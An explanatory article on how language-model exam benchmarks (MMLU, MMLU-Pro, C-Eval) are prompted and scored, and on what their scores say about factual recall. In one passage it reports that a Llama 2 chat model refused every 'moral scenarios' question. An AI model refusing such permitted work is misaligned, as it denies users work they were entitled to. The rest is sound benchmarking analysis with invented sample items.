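# Measuring factual recall in language models with few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts: MMLU, C-Eval and BBH

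## How a language model is given a multiple-choice exam

A benchmark for language models is an exam with a fixed set of questions and an answer key. Developers run a model on it and publish the percentage of correct answers, which readers use to judge what the model knows and how well it reasons. The best known benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has four-option questions on 57 subjects. C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of tasks that depend more on reasoning than on stored facts.

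People use exam scores partly to measure factual recall, which is a model's ability to produce a fact stored in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without a search engine or other tool. An exam score measures this only indirectly. The evaluator must decide how to lay out the question, whether to show solved examples first, whether the model may reason in writing, and how to read an answer off its output. Two laboratories that decide differently can publish different scores for the same model on the same questions without either making a mistake.

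### From question to percentage

The work falls to an evaluation toolkit, software such as LM Evaluation Harness, HELM or OpenCompass that builds the prompts, runs the model and computes the scores. For each question it inserts the wording and the options into a prompt template, which is a fixed layout, and passes the resulting text to the model. What comes back is a set of probabilities or a piece of writing. A scoring rule converts this into one of the options (or into no answer) and checks it against the key. The final score is an average, which Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write as

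$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_i = a_i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $a_i$ is the correct option for question $i$, and $\hat{c}_i$ is the option that the scoring rule takes as the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Accuracy therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, since a different rule can give a different $\hat{c}_i$ for the same model. It also depends on how the scores are averaged. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that averaging over all MMLU questions gives a result several percentage points different from averaging over the 57 subject scores.

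### What the model returns

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding. The software can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a "temperature" setting that controls how random the choice is. An evaluator can therefore either compare the probabilities of continuations fixed in advance or let the model write an answer and grade the text, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains.

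How a model responds to an exam question depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a bare question with another question. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow instructions, often with human feedback, and tends to reply conversationally, sometimes opening with "Sure" and sometimes declining to answer. Reasoning models are trained to write out reasoning before they answer, without being prompted to. This text is usually called thinking, and users can switch it off in some models.

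### Prompting regimes

The prompting regime is the combination of two choices: how many solved examples, or exemplars, stand in the prompt before the test question, and whether the model must answer at once or may reason in writing first. Here is an invented question in the barest regime, zero-shot (no exemplars) and answer-only (no written reasoning):

```
Why are ocean tides largest at new moon and full moon?
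A. The Sun and Moon pull along one line
B. The Moon is nearer
C. The Earth spins faster that day
D. The wind blows toward land
Answer:
```

With exemplars the prompt becomes few-shot, or k-shot if there are exactly k of them. This is the one-shot version:

```
Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen
B. Argon
C. Nitrogen
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer: C

Why are ocean tides largest at new moon and full moon?
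A. The Sun and Moon pull along one line
B. The Moon is nearer
C. The Earth spins faster that day
D. The wind blows toward land
Answer:
```

For chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the exemplar's answer includes the steps that lead to it:

```
Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen
B. Argon
C. Nitrogen
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer: Air is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen. Argon and
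carbon dioxide make up about 1%. The answer is C.
```

Why are ocean tides largest at new moon and full moon?
A. The Sun and Moon pull along one line
B. The Moon is nearer
C. The Earth spins faster that day
D. The wind blows toward land
Answer:
```

A model that follows the pattern will now write a sentence or two about where the Sun, Earth and Moon are at new and full moon, and finish with "The answer is A."

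*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the few-shot method standard and introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues gave the model as many exemplars as would fit, typically 10 to 100, without changing its parameters. Some of their tests were "closed-book" questions, where the model had to write the answer with no options and no documents to consult. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% with one exemplar and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, the corresponding figures were 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5%. The exemplars came from a separate training set, so they could show the model what kind of answer to give but generally not the answers themselves. Most of the 27-point gain on WebQuestions must therefore reflect facts that GPT-3 had already stored but that the zero-shot prompt failed to bring out. Brown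 and colleagues suspected that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the model's training data.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes learning from examples in the prompt as pattern completion and says that fine-tuning with human feedback particularly improves zero-shot ability. If so, a base model should gain more from examples than an instruction-tuned one, and a zero-shot comparison between the two partly measures how well each follows instructions.

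Chain-of-thought prompting came two years after GPT-3. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight arithmetic exemplars with written-out reasoning before school mathematics problems. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems. On single-step problems, the change was tiny or negative. Small models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with ordinary exemplars.

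Wei and colleagues ran a control experiment that matters more for factual recall than their headline result. To test whether the written reasoning in the exemplars merely helps the model reach knowledge it already has, they moved the reasoning in each exemplar to after the answer. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of ordinary few-shot prompting, and they concluded that the steps do more than activate knowledge. That seems right for arithmetic. But in the altered version the model also gave its answer before writing any reasoning, so the experiment can't rule out that writing down one fact helps the model retrieve another.

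A model can also be prompted to reason step by step without exemplars. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the question. They ran the model once to produce the reasoning, then again with that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" added to the prompt to get the answer. This raised the accuracy of an instruction-tuned GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith, but lowered it from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which requires little calculation.

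### Four ways to mark one answer

Write $x$ for the whole prompt, up to and including "Answer:". The simplest rule looks at the next-token probabilities of the option letters and takes the highest:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(c \mid x)$$

A second rule ignores the letters and asks how probable the full text of each option is as a continuation. If the text of option $a$ consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, its probability is the product of the token probabilities. Toolkits add up logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking without vanishingly small numbers:

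$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The option with the highest sum (the one closest to zero, since all the sums are negative) counts as the model's answer. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so this rule leans toward short options, as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains. Hence a third rule, which divides by length:

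$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{a} \; \frac{1}{m_a} \log P(a \mid x)$$

where $m_a$ is the number of tokens in option $a$. These three are forms of likelihood scoring. The fourth rule is generative. The model writes a text $t$, and an extraction procedure $s$ finds the answer in it:

$$\hat{c} = s(t)$$

A crude way to check the model's answer is to require the first generated token to be the correct letter. Other methods use a pattern rule to search the reply for phrases like "The answer is", or have a second language model read the reply.

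Suppose the correct answer to the tide question is A and, using invented probabilities, the model's most likely next token after "Answer:" is "The", at 0.34. The remaining probability is divided among the four letters.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the full text | Tokens | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | −12 | 8 | −1.50 |
| B | 0.20 | −9 | 4 | −2.25 |
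| C | 0.10 | −14 | 6 | −2.33 |
| D | 0.06 | −15 | 5 | −3.00 |

Scoring by letter probability marks the model right, because A, at 0.30, is more probable than B, C or D, and the rule compares only those four letters, not "The". Scoring by the unnormalised sum of log-probabilities marks it wrong. The sum is −9 for B and −12 for A, so "The Moon is nearer" is about twenty times as probable as the correct option, which is twice as long. Dividing each sum by the option's length restores A, at −1.50 per token. Exact match on the first generated token marks the model wrong, since greedy decoding produces "The". If the evaluator had let the model continue to "The answer is A", a rule that matches that pattern would have marked it right.

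None of the rules is the correct one. Letter probability is lenient because it can give credit for a letter the model would not have written. In an example from Hugging Face, the most likely next token after a biology question was "Zygote", but the model still earned the point because the correct letter was the most likely of the four. Length normalisation by token count makes the score depend on the tokeniser, because models split text into tokens differently. Some toolkits instead divide by the number of bytes, which is roughly the number of characters. For the tide question, this keeps A first but moves C above B. Brown and colleagues used another correction on three datasets, dividing each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:". They said they did this because it raised scores on the development data.

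With real models the gaps can be very large. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It scored 72.4% when they showed only the question and compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, but 26.5%, hardly better than guessing, when they listed the options and compared the probabilities of the letters. The lower score reflects trouble with the format rather than a lack of science knowledge. Mixtral-8x7B did better with letters on the harder ARC-Challenge questions, scoring 81.3% compared with 56.7% on answer texts. Scoring every model the same way is consistent, but it may still favour some of them.

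Instruction-tuned models are harder to score because the letter with the highest first-token probability may differ from the answer the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two on MMLU in *My Answer is C*. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the two differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. For Mixtral, they differed on 9.0% of questions and the accuracies were almost equal. The Llama model also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject. Scoring by written answer counts these refusals as failures, while scoring by first token still selects a letter.

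When a model writes out its answer, software has to extract the chosen option from the text. Molfese and colleagues had people extract the answers from 1,000 replies and compared the results with those of automatic methods. When the prompt dictated a format such as "Answer: C", a pattern-matching rule agreed with the human readers almost perfectly (97.9 on a scale, Cohen's kappa, where 100 is full agreement). With free chain-of-thought replies, agreement fell to 84.3. This drop is enough to change a conclusion. The pattern rule gave an average accuracy across eight small models, on a corrected subset of MMLU, of 57.7% for format-constrained answers and 57.6% for chain-of-thought answers, so reasoning appeared not to help. A language model trained to extract answers gave 58.0% and 60.3% on the same replies. The pattern rule had found no answer in about 8% of the chain-of-thought replies.

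Even the phrase that asks for the final answer can change a model's score. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues got 12.7% zero-shot with a phrase tailored to the answer format and 54.3% with a plain "The answer is". Adding chain-of-thought prompting raised the first score by 42 points, to 54.8%, but lowered the second by 2 points, to 52.3%.

### Recalling, recognising and deriving

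A model can reach a correct answer by recall, recognition, elimination or derivation. If it is given the tide question without options and writes that the Sun and Moon pull along the same line, it has recalled the explanation. If it is given the four options, it only needs to recognise the right one, and if it can rule out the Earth's spin and the wind, it has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly. A model that has never stored the explanation can still derive the answer if it has stored the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon at new and full moon.

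The closed-book tests of Brown and colleagues come closest to measuring recall, though the model could still derive some answers. Likelihood scoring over fixed options measures recognition, even when the prompt doesn't display the options, because the rule considers only those four strings. Chain-of-thought lets the model derive answers, so if it raises a score on a knowledge exam, the model may have retrieved more facts or made better use of the ones it had. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the percentage alone, or rule out that the model used shortcuts. Molfese and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models did well on multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the questions, presumably by exploiting clues in the options.

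### Guessing and sampling error

Blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so scores should be compared with this chance level rather than with zero. If a model knew a fraction $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest blindly, its expected accuracy would be $k + (1-k)/4$, and a score of 70% would correspond to knowing 60% of the answers. This is only a rough estimate of how much guessing inflates a score, since models often partly know an answer. A score far below chance usually points to a problem with the format, as with the 12.7% on StrategyQA, where random guessing between yes and no would score about 50%.

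Scores also vary with the luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool, and asks how far the score might lie from the model's accuracy on the whole pool. A question marked right or wrong has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. Averaging $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$, and the square root is the standard error. For 70% on 14,079 questions, the size of MMLU's test set:

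$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{14{,}079}} \approx 0.0039$$

The standard error of a 70% score on the full test is about 0.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from roughly 69.2% to 70.8%. For the same score on a single subject with 100 questions, the standard error is 4.6 points and the interval runs from about 61% to 79%.

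A comparison of two models has to account for the error in both scores. If their results are treated as independent, two models near 70% on the full test must differ by about 1.1 points to be distinguishable at the usual 5% level. Miller recommends comparing them question by question instead. Models tend to miss the same questions, and with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the threshold drops to about 0.8 points. The threshold is higher on smaller exams. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such calculations, a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within sampling error.

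This standard error covers the sampling of questions and nothing else. In particular it leaves out the choice of prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of a score by source. Stripped to two terms, his formula is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{v}$$

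where $v$ is the number of prompt wordings that the evaluator averages over. More questions shrink the first term and leave the second alone. In his MMLU experiment, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The variation among questions was much the larger source of error there, but he was working with about 200 questions. With 14,079 questions and one prompt, a spread of 1.4 points is more than three times the standard error computed above.

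How much this changes a ranking depends on how many prompts the scores are averaged over. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models on MMLU under 100 prompt variants and found that the order of the models depended more on the choice of subjects than on the choice of prompts. The scores were averages over all 100 variants, though, and an evaluator who runs a single template doesn't have that averaging to reduce the effect of the prompt.

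## MMLU: five examples and four answer letters

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to measure what a language model learns in pretraining, when it learns to continue text from the internet and books. Most earlier benchmarks included a large set of training questions. MMLU has none, because people learn a subject like law mainly by reading about it, and because fewer than 5,000 questions from the US multistate bar exam are available. A model that does well should therefore have learned what it needs from its pretraining text.

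Graduate and undergraduate students collected the 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Many are practice questions for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. The 57 subjects run from elementary mathematics to professional law and include virology, marketing, moral disputes and "global facts". Each subject has five questions for use as prompt examples and at least 100 test questions. Another 1,540 questions are for tuning settings, and the test set has 14,079.

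### The original prompt

The prompt opens with a line that names the subject. Up to five exemplars follow, then the test question, and the text stops after "Answer:". With invented questions, it looks like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(A) Venus (B) Mars (C) Mercury (D) Earth
Answer: C

[four more solved astronomy questions]

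Why are ocean tides largest at new moon and full moon?
(A) The Sun and Moon pull along one line (B) The Moon is nearer
(C) The Earth spins faster that day (D) The wind blows toward land
Answer:
```

The letter-probability rule then takes the most probable of A, B, C and D as the answer. The model generates no text, so it can't refuse, ramble or reason in writing before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is hard to grade and has no standard metric.

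Every model gets the same five examples in a subject, which removes one source of variation between laboratories. The rest of the protocol was less fixed. The MMLU paper describes the prompt as including the words "(with answers)", but its printed example leaves them out. Such small differences can affect scores. By 2023, three toolkits were giving the same models different MMLU scores, and even the order of the options can change a result.

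### The first scores

| Test-taker | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | | 25.0% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | few-shot, letter probabilities | 25.9% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | few-shot, letter probabilities | 24.9% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | few-shot, letter probabilities | 26.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | few-shot, letter probabilities | 43.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | zero-shot, letter probabilities | about 37.7% |
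| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | trained on other question sets, overlap with written answer | 48.9% |
| Crowd workers | | 34.5% |
| Experts | estimate | 89.8% |

In 2020, only the largest GPT-3 model did clearly better than guessing. With the previous section's rough correction for guessing, its five-shot score of 43.9% corresponds to recalling about 25% of the answers, and its zero-shot score corresponds to recalling about 17% of them. As on WebQuestions, the examples probably helped the model use knowledge it already had.

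UnifiedQA scored higher than GPT-3 with a fraction of the parameters, but the test conditions differed. UnifiedQA had already trained on other question-answering datasets, and its answer was taken to be the option that shared the most tokens with its output. Its accuracy also depended on format, falling by several points when Hendrycks and colleagues removed an end-of-text marker from the input. Comparisons of MMLU scores have therefore mixed prompting regimes and scoring rules since the first paper.

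The human figures also need careful reading. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had no special training in the subjects. The expert figure is an estimate that combines 95th-percentile scores on the real exams (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) with educated guesses where no such data existed. This method is too imprecise to justify the figure's decimal place, but developers later treated the figure as the bar for expert performance, most prominently when Google announced a score of 90% for Gemini Ultra.

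GPT-3's results by subject ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects were in science or mathematics and involved calculation. It scored 47.4% on college medicine and 29.9% on elementary mathematics, though one would expect a person to do better on the mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 learned facts more readily than procedures. For example, GPT-3 correctly spelled out what the letters stand for in the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

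That explanation is plausible, but the protocol also makes calculation harder by not allowing written work. A person who had to name a letter immediately after reading the question would also do worse on arithmetic than on geography. The low mathematics scores therefore reflect both the model and the protocol.

Some errors on factual questions were near misses. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, in 23 pairs. The model had evidently stored something about human chromosomes, but it scored zero on the question, the same as a model that had stored nothing.

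### How much of MMLU is recall?

Subject names give a rough idea of how many MMLU questions need calculation. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) regrouped 13,937 MMLU questions into 14 disciplines. (This is a different team from the Wang, Ma and colleagues who compared first tokens with written answers.) Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering account for 2,140 questions, or 15%. Not all of these need calculation, and some questions in business and economics do.

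In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) give a second estimate. They looked for an equals sign in either the question or a model's written reasoning, and found one in 8% to 11% of MMLU questions, depending on the model. So about a tenth of the exam, perhaps somewhat more, is calculation.

The other nine tenths include questions that require more than recall. One law question describes a salesman who ignores a warning sign, drives up to a house and is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway, and asks whether he can recover damages. The model has to recall the rule on defending property and apply it to the facts. A medical question gives a patient's blood values after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged vessel explains them. The model has to connect low calcium with the parathyroid glands, and the glands with the artery that supplies them. Each link is a stored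 fact, but the question may never have appeared in this form in the training data.

Like an ordinary knowledge exam, MMLU requires both recalling facts and combining them. If written reasoning helps only with calculation, it should have little effect on the total score.

### What written reasoning does to the score

Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, found that chain-of-thought prompting lowered the MMLU score of PaLM 540B, Google's largest base model at the time, by about 8 points. Wang and colleagues found smaller losses in two small base models, with Llama-3-8B falling from 66.6% to 62.7% and Gemma-7B from 66.0% to 62.4%. Their figures are more mixed than their conclusion that chain-of-thought hurts performance on MMLU, since GPT-4-Turbo's score barely changed and GPT-4o and the instruction-tuned Phi-3-medium each gained about 1.5 points.

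Chain-of-thought prompting can lower a model's score even if its factual recall is unchanged. Letter scoring always yields an answer, but a written chain can go off topic, stop early or end in a form that the extraction rule misses. Small base models are probably more prone to these failures.

Sprague and colleagues first went through all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answering, in a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it.

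They then ran 14 instruction-tuned models on 20 datasets themselves, with greedy decoding. For the direct-answer prompt, they instructed the model to answer immediately and checked that the answer appeared within the first 60 characters of the reply. They also adapted the extraction rule to each model and dataset until it extracted an answer from at least 85% of replies.

On MMLU, zero-shot chain-of-thought improved all 14 models, by 0.2 to 5.1 points and by about 3 on average. Sprague and colleagues also tested ten of the models with five exemplars, and the average gain for those ten fell from 3.3 points zero-shot to 2.5. For the larger Qwen 2 model, the gain fell from 3.5 points to 0.9, mainly because the exemplars raised its direct-answer accuracy from 77.8% to 81.8%. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the gain became a loss of 0.9 points. Models can therefore get some of the apparent zero-shot benefit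 of reasoning from seeing the format instead.

To find out where the gain came from, Sprague and colleagues split the questions by the equals sign. If a fraction $f$ of questions has one, the overall gain $\Delta$ is a weighted average of the gains in the two groups:

$$\Delta = f\,\Delta_{=} + (1-f)\,\Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

For GPT-4o, $f$ is 0.103 and the total gain is 4.2 points, with 2.4 from the first term and 1.8 from the second. Dividing each contribution by its share of the questions gives a gain of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and about 2 points on the rest. The effect on calculation is more than ten times as large, but averaging over all of MMLU dilutes it because such questions are rare.

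The paper's abstract states the finding more strongly, saying that direct and chain-of-thought accuracy are almost identical unless an equals sign is present. The introduction attributes as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought to questions with an equals sign. That figure is near the top of the range across the 14 models, and the median is about 62%. The share is 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 58% for GPT-4o, 29% for Mistral 7B and 10% for Llama 2 7B.

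The subject scores are consistent with the main finding. For Llama 3.1 8B, chain-of-thought raised elementary mathematics from 46.8% to 88.4% and high school mathematics from 39.6% to 71.5%, so the answer-only protocol had understated the model's mathematical ability. But the model's third-largest improvement, measured by the share of errors removed, was in "miscellaneous", which rose from 83.9% to 89.9% on 783 questions. That subject mixes agriculture and pop culture with rough numerical estimates, so the rise could come from calculation or from better recall.

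The equals sign is a crude marker because it depends on what the model happened to write and misses reasoning in words. For example, each "moral scenarios" question requires two separate judgements and then a choice of the option that combines them, which takes a little logic but no equation. So the remaining gains of a point or two don't show whether reasoning retrieved extra facts.

Missing answers also make the gains harder to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 0.2 points from chain-of-thought prompting in the main results, where the extraction rule found no answer in 3.2% of its chain-of-thought replies and 0.7% of its direct ones. The same model gained 1.9 points in the analysis by equals sign, which leaves out questions without a final answer.

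Sprague and colleagues also tested planning and execution separately on mathematics and logic problems. Writing a plan and then answering immediately accounted for little of the improvement from chain-of-thought prompting. Most of it came from working through the steps, and having a program execute the plan usually worked even better. This suggests that the MMLU gain in mathematics comes from computation the model could not do in a single step.

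### MMLU-Pro: more options and more calculation

By mid-2024, several leading models scored between 86% and 87% on MMLU, about the same as GPT-4 in March 2023. Wang and colleagues designed MMLU-Pro to tell such models apart again. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. This removed 57% of the questions in history and 55% in psychology, but only 16% in mathematics. Small models most easily answered questions about widely known facts, so this step alone shifted the exam away from plain recall.

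The team then added problems from a science and engineering website and from two collections of university-level problems, and had GPT-4-Turbo write more wrong options to bring the total to ten per question. Experts checked the answers and reviewed "wrong" options that Gemini 1.5 Pro had flagged as possibly right. The review removed some options, so the finished exam's 12,032 questions have 9.47 options on average, and random guessing scores about 11%.

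Chain-of-thought with five exemplars is the standard regime for MMLU-Pro. A pattern rule looks for the answer in the reply and, if two attempts fail, the software picks an option at random. The effect of reasoning is much larger than on MMLU, as the results of Wang and colleagues show:

| Model | Gain on MMLU | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, chain-of-thought | Gain on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
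| GPT-4o | +1.5 | 53.5% | 72.6% | +19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | −0.2 | 48.4% | 63.7% | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | +1.4 | 47.5% | 55.7% | +8.2 |
| Gemma-7B | −3.6 | 27.0% | 33.7% | +6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.9 | 31.5% | 35.4% | +3.9 |

Questions containing an equals sign account for most of the difference between the exams in how much chain-of-thought prompting helps. Sprague and colleagues found the sign in 35% to 44% of MMLU-Pro questions, around four times the proportion in MMLU. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro score by 17.7 points, of which 17.1 came from questions with an equals sign. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose by about 1 point. MMLU-Pro therefore measures a different mix of abilities from MMLU, and a low score on it is weaker evidence that a model lacks facts.

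Knowledge still matters on MMLU-Pro. Experts reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's errors for Wang and colleagues and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge of the field and 12% to miscalculation. The model often recalled the right information and then reasoned badly with it, which a reader can learn from its written answers but not from its accuracy score.

MMLU-Pro scores also depend less on the wording of the prompt. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's score typically varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU, and in the worst case by 11. On MMLU-Pro the variation was usually about 2 points and at most 3.7. Even 2 points is well above the sampling error on an exam of this size. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can exploit shortcuts more easily when there are only three wrong options, which makes its score less stable. They changed the questions and the number of options together,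 so we can't tell from the comparison which change made the scores more stable.

### Wrong answers in the key

Scores levelled off partly because some of MMLU's official answers are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each of the 57 subjects. They checked first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the answer key. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, contains 5,700 questions with a label for each error.

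Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions. In about a third of them the answer key had the wrong option, often for simple questions, which suggests that the material was copied incorrectly from its source. Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, and the end of the question became option A while the real option D was lost. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere. In one formal logic question, one formula is marked right and another wrong, although they differ only by a pair of redundant brackets.

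Gema and colleagues found errors in more than 9% of a sample of 5,700 MMLU questions. The sample has the same number of questions from each subject, but the subjects differ greatly in size, so they estimate a separate error rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole.

These two rates imply different ceilings. A model that answered every sound question correctly and failed every flawed one would score about 93.5% averaged over questions, but about 91% averaged over subjects. A model can exceed these scores because it can still match the key on a flawed question by guessing the intended meaning of an unclear one, picking the favoured of two correct options, or being lucky. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* (Thompson, 2024) lists a ceiling of about 91% in the same table as a top score of 92.3%, for OpenAI's o1-preview.

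More troublingly, a model may match a wrong answer key because it saw the key in training. Gema and colleagues found that models did as well or better on flawed questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, which they take as possible evidence that the models had memorised the questions from their training data. Hendrycks and colleagues had looked for memorisation in GPT-3 by checking whether it did better in subjects whose questions it could predict more accurately, and it did not. But they tested that one model in 2020, and MMLU has been public ever since. If later models memorised parts of the key, their scores partly reflect recall of the test's own answers, which MMLU was not meant to measure.

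The errors' effect on rankings is less clear. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th to first in virology once they removed the flawed questions, but it ranked 16th on HELM's full leaderboard and first in a comparison of only ten models. The sample also had only 43 sound virology questions, so a single question separates the four models tied for first, at 93%, from the next group, at 91%. The evidence that scores rose is far stronger. All ten models had scored between 55% and 60% in virology, and they scored between 86% and 93% on the sound questions, so the original scores greatly understated their factual recall in the subject.

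In the same comparison, GPT-4 scored 91% on human sexuality in HELM's run but 43% on the sound questions. Removing bad questions could not lower the score that far unless most of the subject's questions were flawed, so errors in the answer key can't explain the drop. Something else must have differed between the two runs, possibly refusals or a change in the answer format.

### MMLU in 2026

Frontier models now score close to the maximum that MMLU's answer key allows. Atlan's *LLM benchmarks explained* reports that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts them above 88%. The ceiling is somewhere above 91%, so the remaining differences between models are no larger than those that a new prompt or a different averaging method can produce.

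MMLU-Pro has also become saturated, and faster than MMLU did. GPT-4o had the top score in June 2024, with 72.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview has since reached 90.1%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm dropped MMLU-Pro and two other benchmarks from its main index, and now lists MMLU-Pro under "legacy evaluations" in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a description of its methods. Its additional tests still include Global-MMLU-Lite, a short multilingual version of MMLU.

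Researchers continue to use both exams, mostly to study something other than which model is best, as in the 2026 experiments on prompt wording and ranking uncertainty in the previous section. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions to test methods for estimating the probability that a model's answer is right. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) uses MMLU-Robust, which gradually adds plausible wrong answers to MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions, to see how a model's internal activity changes as the same question gets harder.

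## C-Eval: Chinese exams under three prompting regimes

MMLU covers US foreign policy and includes questions from American law and medical exams, so a high score is weak evidence that a model knows Chinese law, history or politics, even if the test is translated. *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai et al., 2023) therefore compiles a counterpart from exams written for Chinese pupils, students and professionals. It tests the same models under three prompting regimes, and some scores differ by more than ten points between regimes, with the same questions and model parameters.

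### Questions, exemplars and splits

C-Eval has 13,948 four-option questions in 52 subjects:

| Level | Subjects | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | 7 | 1,409 | geography, physics |
| High school | 8 | 1,594 | Chinese, chemistry |
| College | 25 | 6,249 | Marxism, operating systems, veterinary medicine |
| Professional | 12 | 4,696 | physician, tax accountant, fire engineer |

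Most of the questions come from mock exams that are free online. Some test only recall, such as one about which size of silica dust particle is most harmful to the lungs. Others need several steps of calculation.

Each subject has five development questions, which serve as exemplars. Huang and colleagues divided the rest at random into a validation split for tuning settings (1,346 questions in total) and a test split (12,342). The chain-of-thought exemplars also needed written reasoning. GPT-4 drafted it from the question and the correct answer, following five examples by human writers, and the team revised the drafts by hand. This is a chemistry exemplar, translated and shortened:

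```
A strong acid (pH 2) and a strong alkali (pH 13) form a mixture
of pH 11. What is the volume ratio of acid to alkali?
A. 11:1
B. 9:1
C. 1:11
D. 1:9
Answer: Let's think step by step.
1. The alkali has 0.1 mol/L of OH-, the acid has 0.01 mol/L of H+,
   and the mixture has 0.001 mol/L of OH-.
2. For volumes x of acid and y of alkali,
   (0.1y - 0.01x)/(x + y) = 0.001, so x:y = 9:1.
So the answer is B.
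```

The answer-only version gives only "Answer: B". GPT-4 may have had a small advantage in the chain-of-thought regime because the exemplars resemble its own writing.

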